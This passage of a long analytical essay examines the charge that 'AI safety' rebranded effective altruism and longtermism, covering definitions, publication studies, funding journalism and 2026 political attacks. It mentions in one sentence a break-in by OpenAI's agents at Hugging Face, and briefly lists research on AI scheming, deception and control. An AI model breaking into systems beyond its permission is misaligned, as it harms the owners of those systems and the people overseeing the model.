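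Khlaaf and Myers West's charge is strongest against companies that want to sell AI to armed forces. It fits the wider AI safety community badly. They say AI safety proponents are working to speed up the adoption of AI in defence, but some of the best-known people in that community want to stop AI development altogether. Borrowing a technical term can also be harmless, as when computer scientists took "virus" from medicine. It becomes misleading when the borrowers gain trust that the original users earned, which Khlaaf and Myers West think has happened with "safety case". None of this depends on FTX, and the people with the grievance are engineers in aviation, defence and nuclear power.

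### Three conceptions of AI safety

So at least three groups have a claim to the phrase. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to settle what it ought to mean, and distinguish three conceptions of the field.

Under the *Safety Conception*, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, a project belongs to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

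Suppose one researcher measures racial bias in a hiring tool, another writes a philosophical paper on whether intelligent machines would seek power, and a third builds software that detects when a model receives unusual inputs. Under the Safety Conception, all three work on AI safety. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the philosopher clearly does, the developer does only by arguing that the method will help with dangerous future systems, and the hiring study is marginal at best. The Engineering Conception includes the developer but not the philosopher.

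Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most AI safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often don't act on it. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety shifts between the two. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks from advanced models.

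The two philosophers then ask which concept would be best. They judge each by whether it explains why the standard research topics belong together and whether it helps reduce the harm AI does.

The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first purpose because most technical AI safety work consists of experiments on existing models, with no deep connection to catastrophe. It also separates problems that have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. The Engineering Conception is too narrow in another way, since it leaves out questions that engineering methods don't answer well, such as whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

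On the second purpose, they worry about gatekeeping. If two teams run similar experiments and only one adds a passage on superintelligence, only that team's work will count as safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. A team is more likely to add the passage if it already shares the community's beliefs. The narrow meaning may also let companies talk about safety while resisting useful regulation of the systems they already sell.

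Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in a broader field. This is their answer to people who fear extinction and might object that such a field would neglect the worst dangers. If work on catastrophes prevents more harm than other work, a field that judged projects on their merits would still fund it. They suspect that the comparison would not favor it.

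Their argument about what the field should include is persuasive, but their argument about reducing harm has a gap. They compare a community that ranks every project by the harm it would prevent with communities that don't, so the first naturally prevents more. But adopting a broad definition doesn't make anyone rank projects well. A funder could accept the Safety Conception in full, conclude that extinction is by far the largest harm, and make the same grants as before, so the definition can't settle AlgorithmWatch's dispute about money.

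Ethics scholars might not be entirely happy with it either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that much of these scholars' work concerns power, legitimacy and justice for people AI has already harmed. These are not mainly questions about preventing harm, so part of AI ethics would fall outside even the broadest version of AI safety.

### An old meaning, and an old ambiguity

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". This matters a good deal to the rebrand charge, but they support it only briefly, with a passage in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that a system whose objectives don't fully capture ours is likely to have incentives that conflict catastrophically with what we want. The broader meaning is old too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper they quote that set much of the field's early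 technical agenda, describes the subject as harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems.

An organisation that replaced "existential risk" with "AI safety" in 2023 was therefore using an old term in one of its old senses, which weakens the rebrand charge but doesn't refute it. The organisation could still have chosen the term because outsiders would hear the broader meaning and ask fewer questions. A critic would need evidence about that particular organisation to show this.

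The same history also supports the ethics scholars. For as long as the field has had the label "AI safety", it has used that broad term for a narrower set of concerns, so listeners could have misunderstood it from the start. A legislator might vote to fund an AI safety institute expecting it to examine software that screens job applicants, then find that it mostly tests whether models can help make biological weapons. The legislator would have been wrong about what the money would buy, even if everyone at the institute had used "AI safety" in its usual professional sense.

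The distinction between manifest and operative concepts explains how this can happen without anyone lying. A researcher can sincerely say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, then sit on a grants committee and treat everything short of catastrophe as outside the field. The rebrand charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about misleading people, and here an audience could be misled without anyone intending it. It would be fair to ask the field to explain itself better, but calling the confusion a deception would require more evidence.

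### What researchers do under the label

If "AI safety" has come to mean future catastrophe, most research under that name should be about future catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested this in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review. They searched two large academic databases for work on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. They then excluded work that was off the subject, too specialised or not motivated by a need for safe AI, and sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk.

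The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the errors models make when their data are messy or unusual. The second largest dealt with the lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered the topics closest to the fear of runaway machines, such as whether an agent would let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code.

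This undercuts the claim that catastrophe took over the whole field, but less decisively than it first appears, because the search would have included a paper by an engineer who made an image classifier more robust and never thought of the work as "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also ended their search in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all forum discussions, where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe develops its ideas. The two studies are compatible, since many people work on making AI safe and a smaller group that fears catastrophe has become closely identified with the phrase "AI safety".

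Silva and Oduro started instead with the narrow meaning of safety. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety research only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. By that definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and in 2025 safety overtook it by 69 papers.

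Silva and Oduro expected to find that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and they did. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named a Black community. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. These figures partly reflect the definitions used. Silva and Oduro generally classified studies of social bias in language models as ethics, as they acknowledge. They also didn't count catastrophic risk on its own as a harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be counted among the 89% that mention no such harm.

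Another of their measures avoids the first of these problems. They took all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their field, and checked which vocabulary the abstracts used for the harm. Only three used the language of safety. The rest included studies that found that filters meant to remove toxic language harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Those filters are safety measures, yet the abstracts described even the harm they caused in the language of ethics. This is the study's best evidence for the scholars' complaint about the word "safety".

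Silva and Oduro were surprised by how little of the safety research was openly about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of it. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, fell under scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, or methods for controlling an AI that might work against its users. Topic counts don't measure motives, so this doesn't mean that only 1.3% of the field cares about catastrophe. A researcher may study the inside of a neural network out of fear of extinction and not say so in the abstract. But the counts do suggest that a typical safety paper discusses neither extinction nor injustice and consists mostly of measurements of models.

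The narrow meaning has prevailed much more clearly in the rules that AI companies write for themselves. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set capability thresholds at which a company must act. Most set no such threshold for discrimination. The exceptions they found are NVIDIA's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. At most of the other companies, the safety framework would not require staff to act if they discovered that a model treated Black job applicants unfairly, although the law or another company policy might.

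### Two fields that rarely meet

Even a broad label would do little harm if the people working under it talked to their colleagues in AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined who writes papers with whom. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, 16.9% were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

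They also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than any quarrel between safety and ethics. About half of the authors they mapped (2,328) counted as "mixed" because their papers contained keywords from both fields. Although that criterion is loose, the size of the mixed group makes "schism" seem too strong a word.

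The separation supports one part of the ethics scholars' complaint, that AI safety is a distinct community that doesn't include everyone who works on harm from AI. It can't show that this community took the word "safety" from anyone, since statisticians and economists also write mostly with others in their own field, and neither field took its name from the other.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by the two researchers who reviewed the 383 papers, examines whether the two fields engage with each other. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from the researchers' earlier collection, research labs and individual authors. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It found that 95.4% of the papers barely engaged with the other field. Of the remaining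 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 tried to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to fall in the last group, and safety papers in the first two.

The researchers call the silent majority "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. That is probably unfair to many authors, since someone writing about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss the field's politics. But the majority's silence does mean that open hostility is rare in the research papers, however common it may be on social media.

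They also found that the two fields share several problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Over the years, the language of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers more than the reverse, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. If the change is real, safety researchers are moving towards the subjects that ethics scholars accused them of leaving out.

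## Journalists and government officials: the charge from 2022 to 2026

Most people who have heard of a link between longtermism, FTX and AI safety probably heard of it from a journalist. Reporters found out a lot about who paid whom. They also passed on guesses, usually other people's, about why the recipients talked the way they did, and others then repeated some of those guesses with more certainty.

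### From the crypto scandal to AI

In November 2022, news coverage focused on the fraud at FTX and the philosophy that seemed to have inspired it. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, complained that people were scrutinising effective altruism over the "crypto scandal" but had written less about its influence on AI research, where she said it was driving a race to build harmful systems "in the name of 'AI safety'". She was already attacking "AI safety" as an established term within weeks of the bankruptcy, when hardly anyone had had time to adopt it as a substitute for "effective altruism".

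In August 2023 the news agency AFP linked longtermism to AI without mentioning FTX. In an article The Star published as *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate*, AFP reported that longtermism had helped to frame the debate on AI around human extinction. Critics told the agency that this drew attention away from data theft and biased algorithms.

AFP had documentary evidence for some of this. Musk and Altman had signed open letters warning of extinction. When asked on Twitter how many people could die to stop a dangerous superintelligence, Yudkowsky had answered that enough must survive "to form a viable reproductive population", and he later deleted the message. AFP had less evidence about motives. It noted that Musk and Altman stood to benefit from the warnings, and Torres said that profit motivated much of the talk of extinction, though not Yudkowsky's. Musk and Altman's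 interest is a good reason to check their warnings, but they could profit from the warnings and still sincerely believe them.

AFP also quoted Gebru's remark on X that longtermism is "eugenics under a different name". Torres's Truthdig series made the same claim. AFP was still calling longtermism Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy nine months after FTX failed, so if some organisations had stopped using the word hoping reporters would forget it, they had not succeeded.

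### Students and congressional staff

Two investigations in 2023 drew on much more evidence. Nitasha Tiku's appeared in the Washington Post in July, and the Anchorage Daily News republished it as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the article's subtitle, which described "a billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI".

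The billionaires' backing is well documented. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work against rogue AI. Undergraduates who led campus groups could earn up to $80,000 a year from its new university fellowship. They could also get $14,500 towards health insurance, and the fellowship would cover group expenses of up to $100,000. AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. At Stanford, the foundation gave two professors more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which suggests that it was not avoiding the phrase "existential risk".

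Tiku also reported on Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student who had joined the effective altruism club and helped to organise an AI alignment group. His email advertising the group's seminar to student mailing lists did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. The FTX scandal can't explain that omission, though it looks at first like direct evidence of a rebrand, because Mukobi sent the email in September 2022, about two months before FTX collapsed. The email did mention "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", so students who came to the seminar knew the most alarming part of the message but not which movement the organiser had come from. Some would have wanted to know, especially as Mukobi planned to "funnel" the most promising recruits towards a career in the field.

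In a blog post that summer, Mukobi had written of "reputational hazards". In Tiku's account, he meant the hazards of working in a field that some people consider sketchy, and his remedy was to recruit students and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". Tiku, not Mukobi, lists the association with effective altruism among the field's hazards. She may well be right, but the quoted words don't show that Mukobi planned to keep quiet about the movement.

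A scandal did change the group's behaviour once, when it stopped giving away Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message of his surfaced in January 2023. That scandal had nothing to do with FTX, and the group dropped a book rather than changing its terminology.

The other investigation, Bordelon's (2023) *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, in Bordelon's words, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth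 senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Bordelon documented larger sums for research. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $15.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, who later joined a trust that oversees Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants.

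David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said it was "all kind of hidden". But Bordelon had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's website and a description of their duties on Open Philanthropy's. Voters would not have known to look there, so Skaggs was right to ask for fuller disclosure. His complaint was about who paid the fellows, though, and it would have been the same if they had talked openly about longtermism.

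Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Bordelon had found a difference in wording between two descriptions of the fellowship. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". By October 2023 that language was missing from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

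This could have been concealment, or it could have been a new organisation writing its own description. The same document had said that candidates needn't share "any particular worldview". Either explanation is at odds with the usual story about FTX, because Open Philanthropy was using "global catastrophic risks" three months before the collapse, and the phrase that later disappeared was the one critics regard as the replacement.

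Bordelon documented one explicit request for secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship "off the public internet". RAND said the proposal wasn't final. That may be true, but it doesn't fully explain why he also wanted his authorship kept private.

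Four days after Politico published its investigation, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that it had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had quoted people who suspected concealment, and by writing "covertly" Lazzaro presented their suspicion as a finding.

Bordelon went on to write a series, which a LessWrong user listed in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". That seems fair for fellowships, but they were only ever one part of lobbying. According to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later campaign against strict rules for advanced models brought together IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch.

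### People who say they are not effective altruists

When someone at an AI company denies being an effective altruist, reporters often treat the denial as partial evidence of a connection and list the person's relatives, housemates and funders who are effective altruists. Most of this coverage concerns Anthropic. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo 2026, Axios) collects several of the company's denials. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner 2026) and *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA 2026, an AFP report) describe its ties to the movement, as Bordelon did in 2023.

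| Person | The disavowal | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Has insisted in interviews that he is not a member (Curi and Caputo) | Former roommate of Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy (Bordelon); by reputation a key figure in the movement's early days (eNCA) |
| Daniela Amodei, president | "I don't identify with that terminology", in 2025 (Curi and Caputo) | Married to Karnofsky, now an Anthropic employee and still a leading proponent of effective altruism (eNCA) |
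| Amanda Askell, philosopher and early employee | Effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization" (Curi and Caputo) | Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among early staff and funders (Scribner); Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor, and one of its officers held one of four board seats in 2023 (Bordelon) |

The two columns contradict each other less than they seem to. A person can marry someone close to a movement without joining it, and a company can take money from the movement's believers without making their belief its theme. Askell's statement is the easiest to doubt, because it is about the whole organisation, and so are the ties that Time found. Daniela Amodei's is the most carefully worded. She rejects a "terminology", which leaves open how much of the philosophy she accepts.

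An old statement by either Amodei identifying as an effective altruist would be much better evidence than a shared flat. Torres counts Dario Amodei among "the very first EAs", and AFP says that he "now" distances himself, which implies that he was once closer. But Scribner writes that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. If that's correct, they didn't drop the label after FTX, because they had never used it. AFP's photo caption overstates Dario's distance from the movement by saying that he denies "any link". The article itself attributes nothing stronger to him than saying that he doesn't belong to the movement.

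Anthropic did have reasons to distance itself from effective altruism. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Trump's allies were attacking it. Curi and Caputo report that it had been working to separate itself from the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written by an insider, had warned people in AI safety against disparaging effective altruism, because smart people would connect the two anyway and think worse of both.

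### Officials attack effective altruism by name

The first officials to take up the subject focused on who was behind AI safety groups. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's "AI czar", and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately questioned the groups' motives. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) describes them as alleging that some advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups told Zeff that this was an attempt to intimidate critics.

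The next month Sacks called the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, traced the accusation to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules on AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Sacks concluded that this "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, and cited a poll in which people in China were far more optimistic about it. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the poll is weak evidence that these donors changed American opinion.

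Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, suggested a better test to Roytburg. If the donors had manufactured the public's distrust, he said, people should share the donors' worries, but they mostly worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. He also pointed out that hundreds of groups can use similar language without anyone coordinating them. Weiss-Blatt's map is still good evidence that a small number of people fund much of this work.

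In September 2026 the attacks became official. Several leaders of AI companies had just called for slower development, and Trump had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Then, on 16 September, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump raising a fist, with a caption promising that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military (Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

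A memo against effective altruism was soon circulating in the White House. Its author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a jibe at its concern for animals. A section headed "The Anthropic knot" covered the Amodeis' family and professional ties. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, reported in Axios that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. By November AFP was calling it "a White House memo", which gave it more authority than Axios had reported.

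In the statements that reporters quote, these officials allege that people in the movement fund one another, marry one another and share a strange philosophy, so the public shouldn't trust what they say about AI. None of the officials alleges that the movement changed its name. Claiming that a rebrand had succeeded wouldn't help them either, because they want voters to hear the words "effective altruism". They presumably chose that name because it sounds more foreign than "AI safety".

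The press had already made this easy for them. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says "effective altruists" has become one synonym for AI safety advocates. The summary of Semafor's report on the attacks, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), defined effective altruists as people who "focus on reducing harm from the tech", which leaves out their charitable work, such as funding malaria nets. But once readers treat the two labels as interchangeable, a speaker can't hide much by swapping them.

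Sacks has come closest to alleging a disguise. While he was still AI czar, he accused Humans First, an AI safety campaign with prominent conservative supporters, of being a power play by effective altruists. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the same accusation, calling the group a censorship vehicle that the "Effective Altruist (EA) left" built and "disguised" for people who love liberty. Like the rebrand charge, this accusation involves a deceived audience, but it concerns a front group rather than a change in vocabulary. To prove it, Sacks would have to show that the funders controlled the campaign and hid this from its supporters. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its founding document under their own names, and they may simply have agreed with it.

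Techdirt calls the movement's turn from global poverty to AI a "bait-and-switch". This is nearly the reverse of the rebrand charge, though the two sound alike. Techdirt is accusing effective altruism of changing its cause under the same name, while critics who allege a rebrand think it gave the same cause a new name. Both could have happened at different times, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

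In October 2026, a student newspaper published the most detailed case for coordination, Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Wang investigated the open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had supported the letter, and Wang linked the leaders of one, Guidelight AI Standards, to effective altruism. Page Hedley, for example, had held an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoken at its conference in 2016 and later been a director at Longview Philanthropy, an FTX Future Fund grantee.

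These connections are real, but they don't support everything Wang infers from them. Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, well after the Future Fund had collapsed. Wang also calls the campaign "premeditated", although it followed an event that nobody in it is said to have planned, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. People who have worried about such an accident for ten years will naturally respond quickly when one happens. The campaign's speed and the ties between its members therefore don't show that it was a plot, since friends who already agreed could have acted the same way.

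Even proof of a plot would not show whether AI is dangerous. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* treats the popular versions of all three philosophies as absurd. Its author says their prominence among people who fear AI gives him "a lot of pause", but he adds that their absurdity doesn't justify concluding that "AI is fine".

### The same grants, opposite conclusions

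Trump's officials and the AI ethics critics point to many of the same donors but want nearly opposite things. The administration says the safety agenda would make America fall behind China. Forlini reads the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". This is also an inference about motive, but a fairly safe one, since Sacks has been open about wanting little or no regulation.

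The critics Bordelon interviewed feared that talk of extinction would keep Congress from passing other rules. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, partly to counter Open Philanthropy's network.

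The two camps can still oppose the same bill. Raji disliked the idea of licensing advanced AI because only a few rich companies could meet the conditions, which would entrench them. An official who wants no new regulation would object that a licence slows those companies down. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that such rules would create costs mainly for the largest companies and so help smaller competitors. Raji and the official could both be right, since a law can burden a whole industry and still favour the companies best able to bear the burden. But Raji's objection is a reason to amend the bill to add broader rules on the systems already in use, while the official's is a reason to have no rules.

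Later critics repeat this division. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI policy with the regulation of drones, for which aviation experts spent years studying collisions with passenger jets. Greenwood then imagines the money going instead to young enthusiasts who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly the drones. The joke is unfair to researchers who test real models, but Greenwood uses it to argue for patient, ordinary regulation. Williams, who wants humanists to take over, faults effective altruists for being unable to stop the AI industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, complains that the movement gave Silicon Valley's rich an excuse for oligarchy. A White House adviser could quote all three against effective altruism, but would have to omit the remedies they wanted.

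### The movement's replies

Open Philanthropy answered Sacks in 2025 by denying that it was hostile to technology. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The statement, as she quotes it, mentions neither effective altruism nor existential risk. A critic might see the omission as careful branding, but Open Philanthropy was also directly answering the accusation that it spread doom.

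The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept its name. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in 2026 that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the scrutiny was a chance to open up. He said the movement had suffered several hard years after FTX but was growing again. He thought it would be false "to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the charity work is a front, but it doesn't address the suspicion about the AI work, because a movement could spend most of its money on health and still be evasive about the rest.

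Others objected to the idea of a single movement with a single plan. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, was glad that effective altruism had no leader, but admitted that, as a result, "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Olvera (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority and that much of the movement was not speaking up. She cited an estimate that the movement had saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries, and said that many members, even some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

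## The defence, and the evidence on why the words changed

Critics who call the change a rebrand believe that longtermism is the real reason for working on AI, and that "catastrophic risk" is a more presentable one. Defenders of the reframing reply that many people in the field never needed longtermism. If AI could kill people who are alive now, anyone who wants those people to live has a reason to prevent it, whatever they think about the distant future. On this view, "longtermism" was always a confusing name for the work, and "AI safety" and "catastrophic risk" are plainer and more accurate.

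### The case without future people

Two writers were urging this pitch on the movement months before FTX collapsed. On 11 February 2022, Neel Nanda argued in *Post 45* (Nanda 2022) that effective altruists should stop opening with moral philosophy when they introduced newcomers to their ideas. Nanda had recently joined Anthropic and worked full time on AI safety, but he was "highly skeptical of total utilitarianism", the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live. He cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, and did not really identify as a longtermist. He thought this made no important difference to what he should do. It was enough for him that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and a pandemic at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%.

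Nanda's advice was partly about persuasion. He wrote that both claims already sound weird to most people, and that every extra premise is another place where the listener may give up.

In April, Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement, made the same case more bluntly in *“Long-termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022). He cited a forecast that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He told readers under about 50 that badly controlled AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Yet effective altruists, he wrote, kept opening by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagreed in practice, because most of the pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermist funds supported aimed to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

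By August 2023 there was another argument that the newer terms were more accurate. The Forum post *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification* pointed out that work on AI risk and pandemics had grown a lot, and that many of the newcomers had no strong interest in the long-term future. Calling their work "longtermist" credited them with a motive they didn't have.

This is a good defence of dropping "longtermism", but a less direct one of dropping "existential risk", which Nanda and Alexander both wanted to use instead. Nanda's reasoning can be extended to cover that change too. He admitted that a disaster that killed nearly everyone was much more likely than one that killed everyone. A longtermist has to care a lot about the difference, but Nanda said he cared less because the collapse of civilisation seemed bad enough to spend a career preventing. "Catastrophic risk" better describes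 the concern of someone with his values.

### A sum that counts only the living

Nanda's minimum for the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%. If the disaster came about 15 years from now, roughly 7 billion of today's 8 billion people would still be alive when it happened. Ignoring everyone not yet born, the expected number of deaths is 1% of 7 billion, or 70 million, which is more than four times the 15 million that Nanda attributed to COVID-19.

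So AI is a serious problem even on these terms. But a donor's money can remove only part of the 1% risk. If a programme of research and regulation lowered the risk to 0.9%, it would save an expected 7 million people alive today. Whether that is good value depends on what the programme costs.

| Cost of lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% | Cost per life saved, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|
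| $10 billion | about $1,430 |
| $31.5 billion | $4,500 |
| $100 billion | about $14,300 |

The middle row is the break-even point with preventive malaria medicine. That medicine saves a life for about $4,500, according to a commenter on the Forum copy of Nanda's post, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. The commenter assumed that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would cost $100 billion, and calculated a cost of $1,780 a life by counting seven generations of people. Another commenter put the cost of the same reduction below $10 billion. A third expected the next $10 billion to buy a whole percentage point, and later billions to buy far less. Alexander reached almost the same break-even rate, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, or about $30 million in donations to highly rated charities. He also doubted that anyone could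 reliably calculate chances that small.

At $10 billion, then, AI safety beats malaria medicine even without counting future generations. At $100 billion it loses by a factor of three, and a donor who still prefers it must have some other reason, which may well be longtermism. The calculation slightly favours AI safety because it counts lives instead of years of life, and malaria mostly kills small children. It also assumes that the money helps, but another commenter warned that many people in the field think careless work could make matters worse.

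In the discussion of *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, effective altruists disagreed about whether preventing catastrophes is the best choice for donors who don't count the far future. Tom Barnes, who wrote the post, suspected that a donor who cared only about the present would do more good by helping farmed animals, because AI catastrophe is so hard to prevent, but he hadn't done the calculations. A commenter from the Effective Institutions Project had made rough estimates, and found that preventing catastrophes seemed hard to beat even over ten years, for donors who could accept great uncertainty. Those estimates left out animals.

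The defence therefore shows that someone can sincerely fear AI, and work on reducing its risks, without being a longtermist. Longtermism could still affect which causes a funder chooses. Whether it does depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk from AI, which nobody knows.

### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill disliked the proposed change of words. In 2022, as the early reviews of *What We Owe the Future* were coming in, he replied to Alexander that he got nervous about promoting anything other than "what we fundamentally believe or care about". People who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help animals. In the same way, MacAskill feared, people who came to AI safety only to save their own lives might decide that the danger was small compared with what AI could give them, such as digital immortality, and try to speed up its development.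 They might also neglect futures in which everybody survives but AI permanently locks in bad values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost that way.

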